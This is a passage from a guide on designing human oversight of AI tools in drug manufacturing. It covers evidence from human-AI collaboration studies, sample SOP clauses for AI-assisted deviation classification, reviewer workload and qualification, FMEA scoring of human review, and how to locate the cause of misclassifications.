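- When it sides with the AI against the person, the AI is right more often than not.

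In seven medical studies used to check this, clinicians judged first and then saw an AI's answer. In three of the studies, the clinician and AI together did better than either alone. In a study of knee scans, radiologists who disagreed with the AI kept their own answer 440 times and were right only 202 times. Their final accuracy was 77%, below the AI's 80%. In a study of bowel lesions, clinicians who disagreed with the AI kept their own answer 1,205 times and were right 954 times. Their final accuracy was 80%, compared with 77% for their first answers and 73% for the AI.

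Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that clinicians mostly trusted the AI too little. In all four studies where the pair fell short, clinicians kept a wrong answer against a correct AI several times more often than they gave up a right one. Campagner and colleagues instead attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Judging first may have contributed by committing clinicians to an answer, but none of the studies included a group that saw the AI's answer first. A plant that uses this role should at least have a second person settle disagreements.

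Dividing cases between people and AI can work better than having a person review all of them. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI alone was right 73.3% of the time, and people who saw the AI's assessment of every statement were right 73.5% of the time. The researchers predicted that accuracy would rise to 75.1% if the AI decided the cases where it was confident and people decided the rest with its help. If people decided the rest without its help, they predicted 74.8%. A second experiment broadly confirmed these predictions. Nearly all the benefit came from choosing who decided each case, rather than from people and AI working on the same one.

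That experiment used a 2024 model. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with a leading model from mid-2026, the best policy would send far fewer statements to people and be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. Xu and colleagues found a similarly small gain of 0.4 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. In their data, the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even choosing perfectly between them could have added at most 8.9 percentage points to the AI's accuracy.

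These results seriously weaken the case for justifying human review by average accuracy, and the problem will probably grow as models improve. They are less conclusive about trained inspectors, because the people in both experiments were online workers with no special knowledge. Gor and colleagues studied 23 expert quiz players and found that teams of players and AI outperformed either alone. Practice also changes which kinds of AI assistance help. When Jain and colleagues returned to their pool of fact-checkers, who had gained experience by then, the AI's evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing its verdict and confidence as well made them less accurate.

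### Accountability and unfamiliar cases

One argument for keeping a person in a decision is that someone has to answer for it. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that full automation is sometimes impossible for legal, ethical or safety reasons, and that it then makes sense to compare people using AI with people working without it. One legal limit is that the quality unit at a US drug maker must review batch records.

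This reply justifies making a person responsible, but not necessarily involving a person in every case. A named manager could be accountable for the complaint threshold, the evidence behind it and the monthly audit, and would probably have more real control than someone who approves 300 proposals in a row. Accountability is also a poor reason to keep a review that lets more defects through.

The other reply concerns rare and unfamiliar cases. The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that accurately predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that the man broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula's prediction. Campagner and colleagues use Meehl's term, "broken leg" cases, for those in which a person spots the algorithm's error. Such cases barely affect average accuracy. If 3 complaints in 300 are unlike anything in the training data, getting all three wrong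 lowers accuracy by one percentage point, even though they could be the most important complaints.

People are not automatically better at unfamiliar cases, however. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study of three tasks in which people working with AI did no better than the AI alone on examples unlike its training data. In Meehl's example, the person does better because they have a fact that is not in the formula. In the mathematical model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the value of AI assistance depends partly on how much the person's information overlaps with the AI's. A reviewer who reads the same complaint text as the model may add little, but one who can phone the hospital, or who knows that engineers rebuilt the filling line last week, can catch errors that no threshold would reveal.

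The objection also relies on accuracy, which counts a false alarm and a missed defect as equally bad, but in a critical decision a missed defect is worse. If reviewers can add rejections freely but need a colleague's agreement to clear a flag, they may let fewer defects through even if accuracy falls. This seems to be the best answer to the objection, as long as the plant can handle the false alarms.

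### Matching roles to decisions

Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, modelled how to divide judgement tasks when human time is limited, and checked the model against data on image classification. In the best arrangements, AI handled the easy tasks alone, assisted people where the two performed about equally well, and left the hard ones to people. That is a reasonable starting point, but it aims for the best overall performance. A plant also has to consider how bad an escape would be and whether it could still undo the decision. The table applies these considerations to the example plant and adds two other common types of decision:

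| Type of decision | Suggested role | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Batch release: few cases, hard to undo | A person judges from the full record; AI then acts as second reader | With 40 a month the plant can afford full review, and an AI summary cannot hide a missing deviation |
| Deviation classification: moderate volume, written criteria | A person judges first, then sees the AI's class; a second person must agree before the lower class stands | A serious fault marked minor is the costly error |
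| Complaint triage: higher volume, mostly routine | AI closes only high-confidence cases; a person sees the rest and every report of harm, and audits a sample of closed cases | Most of the benefit comes from the first extra hours of review |
| Microbial plate reading: high volume, well-tested model | AI clears plates at a strict setting; a person reads the rest and audits cleared plates before the laboratory discards them | Nobody can read 2,000 plates carefully, but an audit can reveal a failing model |
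| Machining corrections: complex proposals that software can partly check | Automated checks run first; an engineer then approves each proposal with its evidence | Software can test limits, while the engineer weighs quality against tool wear and time |
| Cosmetic sorting: very high volume, not critical | No routine review; an operator can stop the line | Errors are cheap, and the plant can re-sort the parts |
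| Training drafts: not critical | The trainer edits the draft | Staff work from the approved SOP, so a wrong detail does little harm |

The microbial plates are the hardest case to justify. The decision is critical, but the table leaves most of it to AI because there are too many plates for people to review each one carefully. This is defensible only if the plant has thoroughly tested the model on contaminated plates, including the faint and unusual colonies it is most likely to miss. Without that evidence, people should keep reading the plates.

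## Rewriting the standard operating procedure

At the example plant, reviewers are meant to classify each deviation before seeing the AI's classification. They will do this consistently only if the SOP spells out each step and what to record.

Plants have few models to copy. Anderson reports in *AI Needs Human Oversight To Better GMP Documentation* that only 16% of respondents to an audience poll from a 2026 panel discussion said their organisation used AI or automation in GMP documentation with formal governance and human review. The audience was self-selected, so the figure is a rough guide. No regulator prescribes the sample clauses below.

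### The procedure before and after AI

*Criticality classifications of deviations* (Kern and Schneider, 2020) describes how a drug maker can classify deviations without AI, using PIC/S guidance written for inspectors. A deviation is critical if it results in a product that endangers the patient, even if the plant's controls catch the batch before release. It is major if it is a serious breach that does not put the patient at risk, such as releasing a batch before an investigation is complete. Other deviations are minor. The reviewer can then raise the class if the deviation has recurred, or lower it if CAPA has reduced the risk.

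WHO's definitions instead depend on how likely harm is. A plant has to choose one set of definitions and make sure the model's training cases follow it. Otherwise, the reviewer and the AI will apply different definitions to the same facts.

| Step | Before AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report | The operator describes the event | The same; the reviewer always receives the operator's own words |
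| Scope | – | Software checks that the plant has tested the tool for this site, product and type of event |
| Evidence | The reviewer looks up whatever seems relevant | The reviewer opens a fixed list of records |
| Judgement | The reviewer chooses a class | The reviewer saves a class and a reason before seeing the AI's class |
| Comparison | – | The reviewer sees the AI's class and keeps or changes their own |
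| Disagreement | The reviewer may ask a colleague | The higher class stands unless a second reviewer agrees to the lower one |
| Follow-up | The class determines the investigation and CAPA | The same |

In the new version, comparing the reviewer's class with the AI's and recording the outcome might add 5 minutes to the 20 that the classification takes. For 120 deviations a month, that would add 10 hours, whereas a second opinion from a human reader would take 40. The plant should drop the tool if it never catches a serious fault that the reviewer missed.

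Workflow software can enforce the order of these steps. In *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) propose that the process model, not the AI, should determine the next step. In their example, the software accepts only "minor", "major" or "critical" from a language model and checks that a "critical" classification triggers a notification to the regulator. These controls can prevent a skipped approval, but the language model can still choose the wrong one of the three classes. The paper is a research agenda and reports no tests. A plant could use the same idea to hide the AI's classification until the reviewer has saved their own.

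### Limits, evidence and the first judgement

An SOP that says "AI supports deviation management" sets no limits. Drapeau points out that finding related past deviations and determining a root cause are very different tasks, and that evidence for one does not carry over to the other. A better clause would be:

> The tool proposes a class for deviations in the Building 2 filling area. Staff do not use it for packaging, for complaints or for products launched in the past six months. It does not close deviations, determine root causes or decide what happens to a batch. The reviewer handles any report outside these limits without the tool.

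The limits should match what the plant has tested. Draft Annex 22 from PIC/S suggests dividing test cases into subgroups, such as by site, equipment or severity. A model that is right about 95% of all deviations could still be wrong about most of the serious ones if those are rare. The draft would also exclude language models from critical decisions like this one, so the plant should use a static classifier for now.

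"QA reviews the AI output" is an equally weak instruction, because a reviewer can follow it by reading the word "minor" and signing. The SOP should name the evidence and the order:

> The reviewer opens the operator's original report, the sensor log, the list of exposed batches, and all deviations on the same or comparable equipment in the past 12 months. The reviewer then saves a class and a one-sentence reason. The software shows the AI's class only after both are saved.

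The history matters because a third brief pressure drop in a year may look minor on its own. In *A systematic approach to classify and reduce recurrent deviations*, Carneiro, Miguéis and colleagues count a deviation as recurrent if it happens more than once within 12 months. A model that reads one report at a time cannot detect recurrence.

Herrmann also suggests encouraging staff to decide for themselves before they look at the AI's proposal, and says management must give them time to check it. Direct evidence for deciding first is lacking, but it leaves a record of the reviewer's own judgement.

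### Overruling the AI and settling disagreements

"The reviewer may override the AI where justified" makes agreement the default and puts the burden of proof on the person who disagrees. The SOP could say instead:

> The reviewer overrules the AI whenever the evidence supports a different class. Sufficient grounds include a missing or altered fact, a recurrence, information from outside the report, and a case unlike those the plant has tested. The reviewer gives a one-sentence reason for agreeing or overruling, but does not have to explain why the AI was wrong.

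To support this clause, the form has to store the AI's class in a separate field from the official class. The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), the rules now in force for computer systems in EU drug manufacturing, says that firms should document the reason for any change to GMP-relevant data. If the software fills in "minor" as the official class, overruling it is arguably a change that needs a reason, while accepting it needs none.

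"QA management resolves disagreements" leaves open who decides and which class applies in the meantime. It could also put the decision in the hands of someone who wants the batch shipped. A fuller clause would be:

> If the reviewer's first class, the reviewer's final class and the AI's class differ, the highest stands until a second qualified reviewer agrees in writing to a lower one. The second reviewer has had no part in making the batch or investigating the deviation. If the two reviewers disagree, the head of quality decides within two working days, and the batch stays on hold.

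Drug makers already separate roles in this way. Rombach and colleagues note that the person who investigates a deviation may not approve the resulting CAPA. Busse and colleagues report that the Basel workshop participants also recommended a "four-eyes" check, in which a second person looks at AI-assisted content before formal submission.

The clause can also cover cases where the AI is unsure. Rombach and colleagues discuss a statistical method called conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The plant calibrates the method on old deviations with known classes, so that the set contains the right class in, say, 95% of cases. If the set is "minor or major", the SOP can treat the AI's class as major. But the 95% is an average over cases similar to the old ones, so the method could do much worse on rare faults in the filling room, and the guarantee would not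 carry over to a new site.

### Stopping the tool and working without it

An instruction to "report problems with the AI to IT" leaves the tool running while IT investigates. Reviewers need the power to stop it themselves:

> Any reviewer may switch the tool off at once, without permission. Reviewers must do so if the model version changes without notice, if the tool displays the wrong record, or if the reviewer and the AI both turn out to have classed a serious deviation too low. Only the head of quality may switch the tool back on, after a written assessment.

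Many people should be able to stop the tool, but only a few should be able to change it. Piyush Modi of the drug maker Amneal, one of the panellists in Anderson's article, would limit control to supervisors and the key people who regularly work with the system. In one of Herrmann's case studies, on AI that predicts machine failures, managers wanted only a few "key users" to adjust the system because they feared that other employees would change the warning thresholds to give themselves less work. Plant operators objected that key users might know too little about the machines. Letting operators stop the tool and propose changes for the quality unit to approve would address both concerns.

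Stopping the tool can delay a batch, so the SOP should protect the person who does it. A stop made in good faith should not count against their targets or appraisal, even if it proves unnecessary. A manager whose output suffers should not judge whether the stop was justified. The same protection should cover an operator who halts a filling line because the inspection camera has stopped rejecting vials. Herrmann cautions that management's rules take effect only as far as they become everyday practice, so how managers react to the first false alarm will probably matter more than the SOP's wording.

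The European Commission's annex expects a documented and tested alternative, such as a manual system, for when a system that supports a critical process breaks down. "If the AI is unavailable, staff follow the manual process" does not ensure that anyone has the time or practice to do so. The SOP should describe the alternative:

> While the tool is off, one reviewer classifies each deviation, and a second reviewer independently classifies every deviation from an aseptic area. The deviations manager starts this arrangement within one working day. If the tool was faulty, the quality unit rechecks every deviation classified with it since its last successful test, starting with those linked to batches still on site.

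If 30 of the 120 monthly deviations come from aseptic areas, this takes 40 hours for the first reading and 10 for the second, the same 50 hours as with the tool. A plant whose reviewers only approve AI proposals, at 10 minutes each, needs 20 hours a month and may have staffed for only that. It would then be short of staff without the tool, when the work would take 40 hours.

### What to record

The example entries below are for the pressure fault in the filling room.

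| Field | Example entry | What it is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | 2.3, recorded by the software | Finding every case that a faulty version affected |
| AI output | Minor, confidence 0.81 | Comparing the AI with the final class |
| First judgement | Major, saved at 09:12 | Showing what the reviewer decided alone |
| Evidence opened | Original report, pressure log, batch list, 12-month history | Showing what the reviewer had in front of them |
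| Final decision | Major | Setting the investigation and CAPA |
| Reason | Pressure was below its limit for four minutes while vials were open | Letting a colleague check the judgement |
| Time | Opened 08:52, closed 09:17 | Planning staff hours |
| People | Name and role of each reviewer | Tracing responsibility |

PIC/S's *Chapter 4*, a draft on documentation for drug makers, says that firms should treat at least all data behind quality decisions as raw data. The plant should therefore keep the AI's output even when the reviewer overrules it. The alarm log in PIC/S's *Annex 11*, the draft revision of the rules on computer systems, is a useful precedent. Users cannot edit the log, which records when an alarm sounded, who acknowledged it and when, and any comment about why.

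These records can show that a reviewer opened the pressure log, but not that they read it. The time spent on a review is also a poor measure of care, as Beck and colleagues' experiment showed.

### Whether there are enough reviewers

Reviewing 120 deviations a month at 25 minutes each takes 50 hours. If the plant has two reviewers with 30 free hours each, that is 83% of their combined time, which leaves little room for extra work. If one case in ten needs a second reviewer for 20 minutes, the load rises to 54 hours, or 90%. If one reviewer is away for half the month, only 45 hours remain for at least 50 hours of work.

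Delays also grow faster than the workload. In a standard queueing model with two reviewers and random arrivals, a report waits less than one working day on average when the reviewers are busy 83% of the time, but almost three days when they are busy 95% of the time.

If the volume doubles to 240 cases, the work takes 100 hours, or 167% of the available time. The reviewers could handle 144 cases properly and leave 96 waiting. They could also review all 240 by spending 15 minutes on each, which is less than they need to classify a deviation without AI. Management might easily overlook the rushed reviews, because every record would still have a signature.

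The SOP should therefore set a ceiling, for example 85% of available hours. If the forecast exceeds it, the deviations manager has to add qualified reviewers. If the volume doubles, four reviewers are needed instead of two. Until the new reviewers are ready, cases wait in a queue ordered by apparent risk, and the affected batches stay on hold. Nobody may shorten the review or accept the AI's classifications without it. The PIC/S draft revision of Annex 11 makes senior management responsible for allocating appropriate resources, which should help the quality unit when it asks for staff.

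ISPE's alternative, in which people see only the anomalies that software flags, would save time and may be reasonable for some well-tested types of minor deviation. But it changes the reviewer's role, so the plant should test and approve it as a formal change rather than introduce it just to clear a backlog.

### Qualifying reviewers and keeping their skills

Drapeau argues that a reviewer is qualified for a particular system, version and use, against criteria set in advance, and is never "AI qualified" in general. The reviewer should be reassessed if any of these change. Drapeau compares this to the test that sterile plants run on their filling lines. Staff carry out the whole process with a nutrient medium in place of the drug, so the result depends on the people, the room and the process together.

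A reviewer's qualification test should use the live tool, realistic time limits and old deviations whose correct classes are known, including some that the AI has misclassified. Drapeau recommends testing for specific failures, such as whether the reviewer notices an altered fact or a tool working beyond its intended use. For this SOP, the test could include a serious fault that the AI classes as minor, a recurrence that the report does not mention, and a packaging report that the tool should never have received.

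Repeating the full test for every software version could take a lot of reviewers' time. If the vendor updates the tool monthly and the test takes two hours, two reviewers together lose four hours a month, which raises their load from 83% to 90%. A short briefing seems sensible when an update barely changes the tool's outputs, and repeating the test seems sensible when an update introduces new kinds of error.

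Judging each deviation before seeing the AI's answer helps reviewers keep their skills, since each still classifies about 60 deviations a month unaided. If they only approved AI proposals, the SOP would have to reserve some cases for practice without AI. But reviewers still see the AI's answer afterwards and could gradually adopt its mistakes, as participants did in Vicente and Matute's tissue experiment. Working without the tool for one week each quarter would show whether their judgement has drifted and test the fallback.

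### Changing the model, the site or the product

Under PIC/S's draft Annex 22, change control covers not only the model but also the system around it and the whole process it assists, and the firm has to justify fully any decision not to retest. For deviation classification, that could mean:

| Change | Test of the model | Reviewers | SOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New model version | Rerun a fixed set of old deviations and examine every class that changes | Brief them; retest if the errors are of a new kind | Update the version |
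| New site | Test on that site's own reports | Qualify the local reviewers | Add the site to the limits after the test |
| New product | Test unless its deviations closely resemble those already tested | Train them on the product's risks | Keep the tool off for this product until then |
| New definition of a class | Retest, and probably retrain | Retest on the new definition | Rewrite the criteria |

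The plant should record each use of the fixed set, as the draft also recommends. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes the same cases, its score no longer shows how well it will do on new ones.

A plant can't do any of this if a vendor changes the model without warning. The draft revision of Annex 11 says contracts should cover how the vendor releases new versions and whether the plant can test them first. It also says contracts should include an exit strategy that lets the plant keep control of its data.

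At a new site, the plant could begin by hiding the AI's classifications from reviewers and later comparing them with the reviewers' own. Government of Canada's *PIC/S Annex 11*, an archived older edition, similarly called for firms replacing a manual system to run both systems in parallel for a time. The trial needs to be long enough to include enough serious deviations to test the model. If a site has 12 a month, a three-month trial would include 36. Even if the model classifies all 36 correctly, its true error rate on serious deviations could still be as high as 8%, at 95% confidence.

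### When AI drafts the procedure

A plant may also want AI to write the SOP itself. The main risk is an omission like the one at Purolea. Hubmayr warns in *What You're Not Told by AI* that such omissions are easy to miss in a polished document. For example, a draft without the instruction to check for recurrence would still read well.

Because careful reading alone is not enough, a process expert should list what the procedure must contain before opening the draft, based on the regulations, the current SOP and past deviations, and then check the draft for each item. A second person should compare the draft with the current SOP and explain every missing step. Two reviewers should then use the draft to classify several old deviations, including a critical one, and check whether they reach the known classes. The quality unit should approve the SOP only if these results, the model version and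 the prompt are attached. Asking the same AI whether anything is missing is a weak check, because it may lack the same knowledge both times.

In Pharmaceutical Online's *When To Trust And When To Verify AI-Enabled Validation Systems*, Louie Rayal of the drug maker GSK describes AI-generated content as a starting point that needs expert review and approval. For risk assessments, Rayal thinks AI is most valuable for suggesting problems that a team might overlook. SOPs may likewise be safer if a person writes the draft and AI looks for gaps. If the AI misses a gap, the draft is no worse than before, as long as nobody treats the AI's search as proof that the draft is complete.

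## Counting human review as a risk control

Once an SOP sets out what the reviewer does, the plant has to estimate how much risk the review removes. Manufacturers often do this with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table that lists the ways a process can fail, how bad and likely each failure is, and what would detect it. The method dates from 1949 and first appeared in a US military standard. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, according to *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022). Makers of medical products now use it too.

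### How a review gets its score

A team states what each step of a process should achieve and how it could fail, then identifies the possible causes and effects of each failure. For example, a tool that classifies deviations might propose "minor" for a serious event because its developers never trained it on reports of that kind. As a result, the event might not be investigated, and contaminated vials could reach patients.

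The team then lists the existing controls. A prevention control makes the cause less likely, and a detection control finds the failure before it does harm. The team scores severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10. Higher scores are worse, so a 10 for detection means the plant would almost certainly miss the failure. Traditionally, the team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number (RPN) and works on the failures with the highest RPNs first. Some customers demand action on any failure above a fixed RPN, although Barsalou advises against such cut-offs.

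"Human review" goes into the table as a detection control, a tempting entry because the reviewer is already there. Gaube and colleagues note that people often propose human oversight as a safeguard without specifying what it should involve. A team that writes "quality unit approves each class" and scores it 2 is claiming that reviewers nearly always catch a wrong class. Few plants could support that claim, given Drapeau's observation that most have never measured how many defects their inspectors catch. An untested detection score has the same weakness as the checklists described in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), which are simple but may not work. The paper notes that the alternative, testing real reviewers, takes a lot of resources.

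Under the handbook that the American and German car industry bodies AIAG and VDA published in 2019, human inspection cannot score better than 6 for detection, according to Quality Digest (2020). That limit is a sensible default, but a plant should score each kind of error separately because detection rates vary widely. Siemens inspectors with a heatmap caught nearly all defects, whereas the online workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment missed most errors that required them to apply written definitions.

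Human review can also cause failures, as when Siemens inspectors cleared boards that the AI had correctly flagged. Such failures need their own row in the table.

Hospitals have checked FMEA results against recorded incidents, and the match was poor. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) studied two hospital teams that had analysed the use of two antibiotics. Of 22 relevant incidents over three years, the teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses. The teams' scores for severity and probability did not correlate significantly with the ratings in the incident reports, though the small number of incidents makes this a weak test. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (2021) reports that a British radiotherapy centre's FMEA had failed to anticipate 13 of 38 incidents.

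Untested scores are still common in that field. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* (2026), two physicists scored failures separately, then settled their differences in discussion with the team. The team acted on RPNs of 100 or more and did not analyse how far the two had disagreed. A plant would do better to keep the separate scores. If one person gives human review a 2 and another gives it a 7, the plant doesn't know how well the review works.

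### What multiplication hides

The scores are ordinal, so they give only an order. An 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, explains that multiplication makes sense only on a scale with equal steps and a true zero, such as length. Without these, the same small change can have very different effects. In an example from Shebl and colleagues, two failures with scores of 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8 both have an RPN of 192. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the first but only 24 to the second.

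Multiplying the scores also lets a good detection score offset a deadly effect. Quality Digest compares two equally frequent failures, each with an RPN of 240. One can kill the customer, but the plant catches nearly all cases, while the other is a minor annoyance that the plant hardly ever catches. If the first failure's detection score is only a guess about how well a reviewer will catch it, the plant may put off fixing a lethal fault.

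The 2019 handbook replaces the RPN with an action priority, which the team looks up in a table. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection. For a high priority, the team must improve the controls or document why the existing ones are enough. For a medium priority, it should do one or the other, and for a low priority, it may do nothing. AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* lists GM, Ford, BMW and Volkswagen among the carmakers that accept the handbook.

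Barsalou compared the two methods on 10,000 simulated sets of scores. Of the 3,199 with a high action priority, 249 had an RPN below 100, so a plant with a cut-off of 100 would have skipped about 8% of the most urgent cases. It would also have acted on 625 cases with a low action priority. The scores were random, so the percentages would differ in a real plant.

The action priority is still only as reliable as the scores behind it. It sets the order of work and does not measure risk, so an item rated "low" is not necessarily safe.

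### The classifier at the packaging site

Sachin Bhandari's case in Pharmaceutical Online shows how a reasonable score for human review can become badly wrong. The model had been trained on a sterile site and scored some events at the packaging site too low, but the quality team approved every class the tool proposed for the packaging site. The tool also asked the person raising each incident a few questions, but this did not prevent the low scores. None of the packaging site's deviations was rated high risk in the months that the periodic review compared, so both the model and the approvers must have missed every one that should have been.

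The approvers were supposed to be a separate check, but they probably relied on much of the same information as the model. A report without alarming words looks mild to a person too. The tool had also drafted CAPA text to match the class, so the approver may have seen a consistent proposal. This is a shared error, in which the same feature of the case misleads both the AI and the person checking it.

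In a hypothetical example, the AI classes 5% of serious events too low. If reviewers catch 80% of these errors, 1% of serious events stay classed too low. If the errors look plausible and reviewers catch only 30%, 3.5% of serious events stay classed too low.

The same reviewers could produce both catch rates. Suppose they catch 90% of obvious errors and 30% of plausible ones. In a test where five errors in six are obvious, they would catch 80% overall. If the plant then used the tool at a site where every error was plausible, the same reviewers would catch only 30%. The AI would probably also make more errors there. If it classed 40% of serious events too low, 28% of serious events would still be classed too low after review.

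An ordinary FMEA can easily miss this because it scores occurrence and detection separately, as if they were independent. Barsalou mentions the related weakness that FMEA does not deal with failures in which several events occur together. A team can partly correct for this by writing the shared cause into the row, for example "report from an untested site", and scoring detection for that cause alone.

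### One row before and after redesign

The row below is for a failure in which the example plant's deviation classifier proposes "minor" for a serious pressure fault in the filling room. The scores are invented, and the action priorities follow the handbook's table as Barsalou reproduces it.

| | First version | Same controls, rescored | After redesign | With a software check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
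| Controls | A reviewer approves the proposed class | The same | Software blocks untested uses; the reviewer judges first, from the original evidence | As before, and software holds any "minor" that conflicts with the pressure log |
| Severity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Occurrence | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Detection | 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| RPN | 80 | 320 | 120 | 80 |
| Action priority | High | High | Medium | Low |

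In the first version, the team guessed, without testing, that reviewers would nearly always notice. This gave an RPN of 80, below a cut-off of 100, so the plant would do nothing. A detection score one point higher, at 3, would have raised the RPN to 120 and led to action.

The second column assumes that the plant has tested its reviewers and found that they catch only 30% of plausible errors. The process is just as risky as before, but the plant now knows more about it.

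The redesign reduces occurrence because the tool no longer handles reports from untested sites or products. Detection improves to 6, the best score the handbook allows for human inspection. Severity stays at 10 because better controls do not make contaminated vials less harmful. The plant is safer than it was at the start, but the RPN has risen from 80 to 120, so someone who compared only the first and third columns would conclude that the redesign had made things worse.

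The last column adds a check that does not depend on anyone's judgement. If the logged pressure fell below its limit while vials were open, the software blocks the case from being closed as minor. The RPN is 80 again, as in the first column, but the action priority has gone from high to low.

A plant should be cautious about that "low". When severity is 10 and occurrence is 2 or 3, the priority is high at a detection score of 7 and low at 4, so an untested three-point improvement in detection could hide a serious risk. The table also gives a low priority to any failure with an occurrence score of 1, even if it could kill someone and nobody could detect it. The software block doesn't justify a score of 1, because the tool can still misread reports from sites where the plant has tested it.

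Durivage's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)* offers drug and device makers a simpler table in which a catastrophic failure is never rated below medium. That seems the better choice here because it keeps plant staff asking whether their controls for a lethal failure are good enough.

### Controls that do not rely on one reviewer

Quality Digest retells a case from Shigeo Shingo, a Japanese expert on preventing factory errors. Workers had to place a metal flange squarely in a drill press, and the plant relied on their vigilance. Then someone wired the press so it would not start unless the flange touched all three reference points. The change cost about $25 in 1980s money, and the mounting errors disappeared.

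The client in Bhandari's case now requires a formal change before anyone uses the tool at a new site. That rule depends mostly on vigilance, because somebody has to remember to request the change. Software that refuses reports from unlisted sites would work more like the drill press. The example plant could combine such a block with four other controls. The triggers below are illustrative, and a plant should set its own from its data.

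| Control | Trigger | Response | Owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block on untested use | A report comes from a site, product or type of event that is not on the approved list | The tool proposes no class and the reviewer works without it | Head of quality, who approves the list |
| Input-drift check | More than 10% of a week's reports name no equipment or product found in the training data | The plant switches the tool off for those reports until it has tested them | Engineer who maintains the model |
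| Trending by site and product | 24 deviations in a row from one site include none classed as major or critical | A reviewer rereads them from the original evidence | Head of quality |
| Blind second review of a sample | The second reviewer chooses a higher class | The higher class stands and the team rereads similar cases | Senior reviewer outside the deviations team |
| Downstream tests | A batch with only minor deviations fails a test | The quality unit reopens its deviations | Head of microbiology |

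The block and the drift check act earliest. Input drift means the cases reaching the model now differ from those it learned from. The check does not need correct answers, so it could have picked up the packaging reports within days. In an interview with Pharmaceutical Online, Arif Azad, the Pfizer validation director, lists model drift among the things teams underestimate. But the drift check produces false alarms, since new wording can be harmless, and it misses cases that describe new facts in familiar words.

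Trending takes longer. Suppose 15% of deviations at comparable sites are major or critical, and a site reports 12 deviations a month. A month with no serious deviation would happen by chance about 14% of the time, so it means little. The chance falls to about 2% for two such months in a row and 0.3% for three, which is why the trigger is set at 24 deviations. The plant has to count by site and by product, because a company-wide total can hide one site's missing serious deviations. A packaging site may simply have fewer serious faults, so the right response is to reread the reports before blaming the model.

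Wheeler goes further and says that such charts make FMEA unnecessary for a process already running. That claim is too strong for critical decisions, because a chart needs a run of cases before it shows anything, and some of the batches may have been sold by then.

In a blind second review, a colleague classifies the deviation without seeing the AI's class or the first reviewer's. The sample should come mainly from deviations classed as minor, where the dangerous errors are. If 2 of the 100 deviations classed as minor in a month are actually serious and the colleague reviews 20 of the 100, the chance of including at least one serious deviation is about 36%. Over three such months, it rises to about 74%. The colleague must work from the operator's report and the sensor logs, because the same bland wording could otherwise mislead a third reader.

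Downstream tests are the most independent of these controls, because whether bacteria grow on a plate doesn't depend on how anyone classified the pressure fault. But they come late and cover only samples. They also lose their independence if the laboratory uses the AI's classifications to decide which batches to test more thoroughly.

### Finding where the fault lies

When one of these controls reveals a wrong classification, saying "the AI got it wrong and the reviewer missed it" gives the plant nothing to correct. Pharmaceutical Online's *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Locate*, by the consultant Kayla Britt, gives an example in which an AI agent checks batch records and reports only the exceptions to the quality unit. The agent compares a result with a limit from a document that is current and approved but covers a different strength of the product. The result is within that limit, so the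 agent reports no exception and the quality unit approves the record.

The correction belongs in whatever supplied the wrong document. Retraining the model would not help, because it compared the numbers correctly, nor would retraining the approver help much, since nothing had marked the record as unusual. Britt generally advises finding the origin of a failure before choosing the CAPA, because the origin may be far from where the failure appeared.

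For the example plant, an investigator could start by saving the report, the model version and a copy of what the reviewer saw, and then run four tests:

| Possible location | Test | Result that points there | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Check every input and reference document against its source, correct any errors and rerun the tool | The class becomes right | Repair the source and recheck other cases that used it |
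| Model | Rerun the tool on correct inputs and on similar old cases | The class is still wrong | Retrain the model or narrow its permitted use |
| Interface | Recreate the reviewer's screen | Evidence was missing, hidden or from another batch | Fix the screen and test it with reviewers |
| Reviewer | Give several colleagues the same screen and time limit, without telling them the outcome | Most of them catch the error | Look at workload and pressure to release the batch, then at training |

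Data comes first because a model may look faulty when it has been given the wrong facts. The reviewer comes last because "human error" is an easy conclusion that can end an investigation too soon. If most colleagues also miss the error, the task is too hard as designed, and replacing or retraining one person will not change that. If more than one test reveals a fault, the plant needs more than one correction.

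Some errors have no single cause to correct. Britt argues that a plant can recognise these only if it measured the tool's normal error rate before putting it into use. Suppose the example plant's tool classed 5% of serious events too low in testing. Chance alone would produce at least 2 such errors in the next 20 serious events about 26% of the time, so 2 errors would be unremarkable. It would produce at least 4 only about 1.6% of the time, so 4 errors suggest that something has changed. But the plant should investigate even 2 errors if they have something in common, such as the same product. According to Britt, an investigator can attribute an error to normal variation only after ruling out defects that the plant could correct.

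Quality Digest describes an AIAG problem-solving guide that looks for three root causes, which suits shared errors well. In the packaging case they would be:

- **Why the error occurred:** the client had not trained the model on packaging reports.
- **Why it escaped:** approvers saw one plausible report at a time, and nobody compared sites until the periodic review.
- **Why planning did not prevent it:** the client could start using the tool at a new site without a formal assessment.

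The client's new change procedure deals with the third cause and should prevent the first at other sites, but it does less about the second. If the tool failed in another way at an approved site, the approvers would still look at one report at a time, so the client also needs regular trending.

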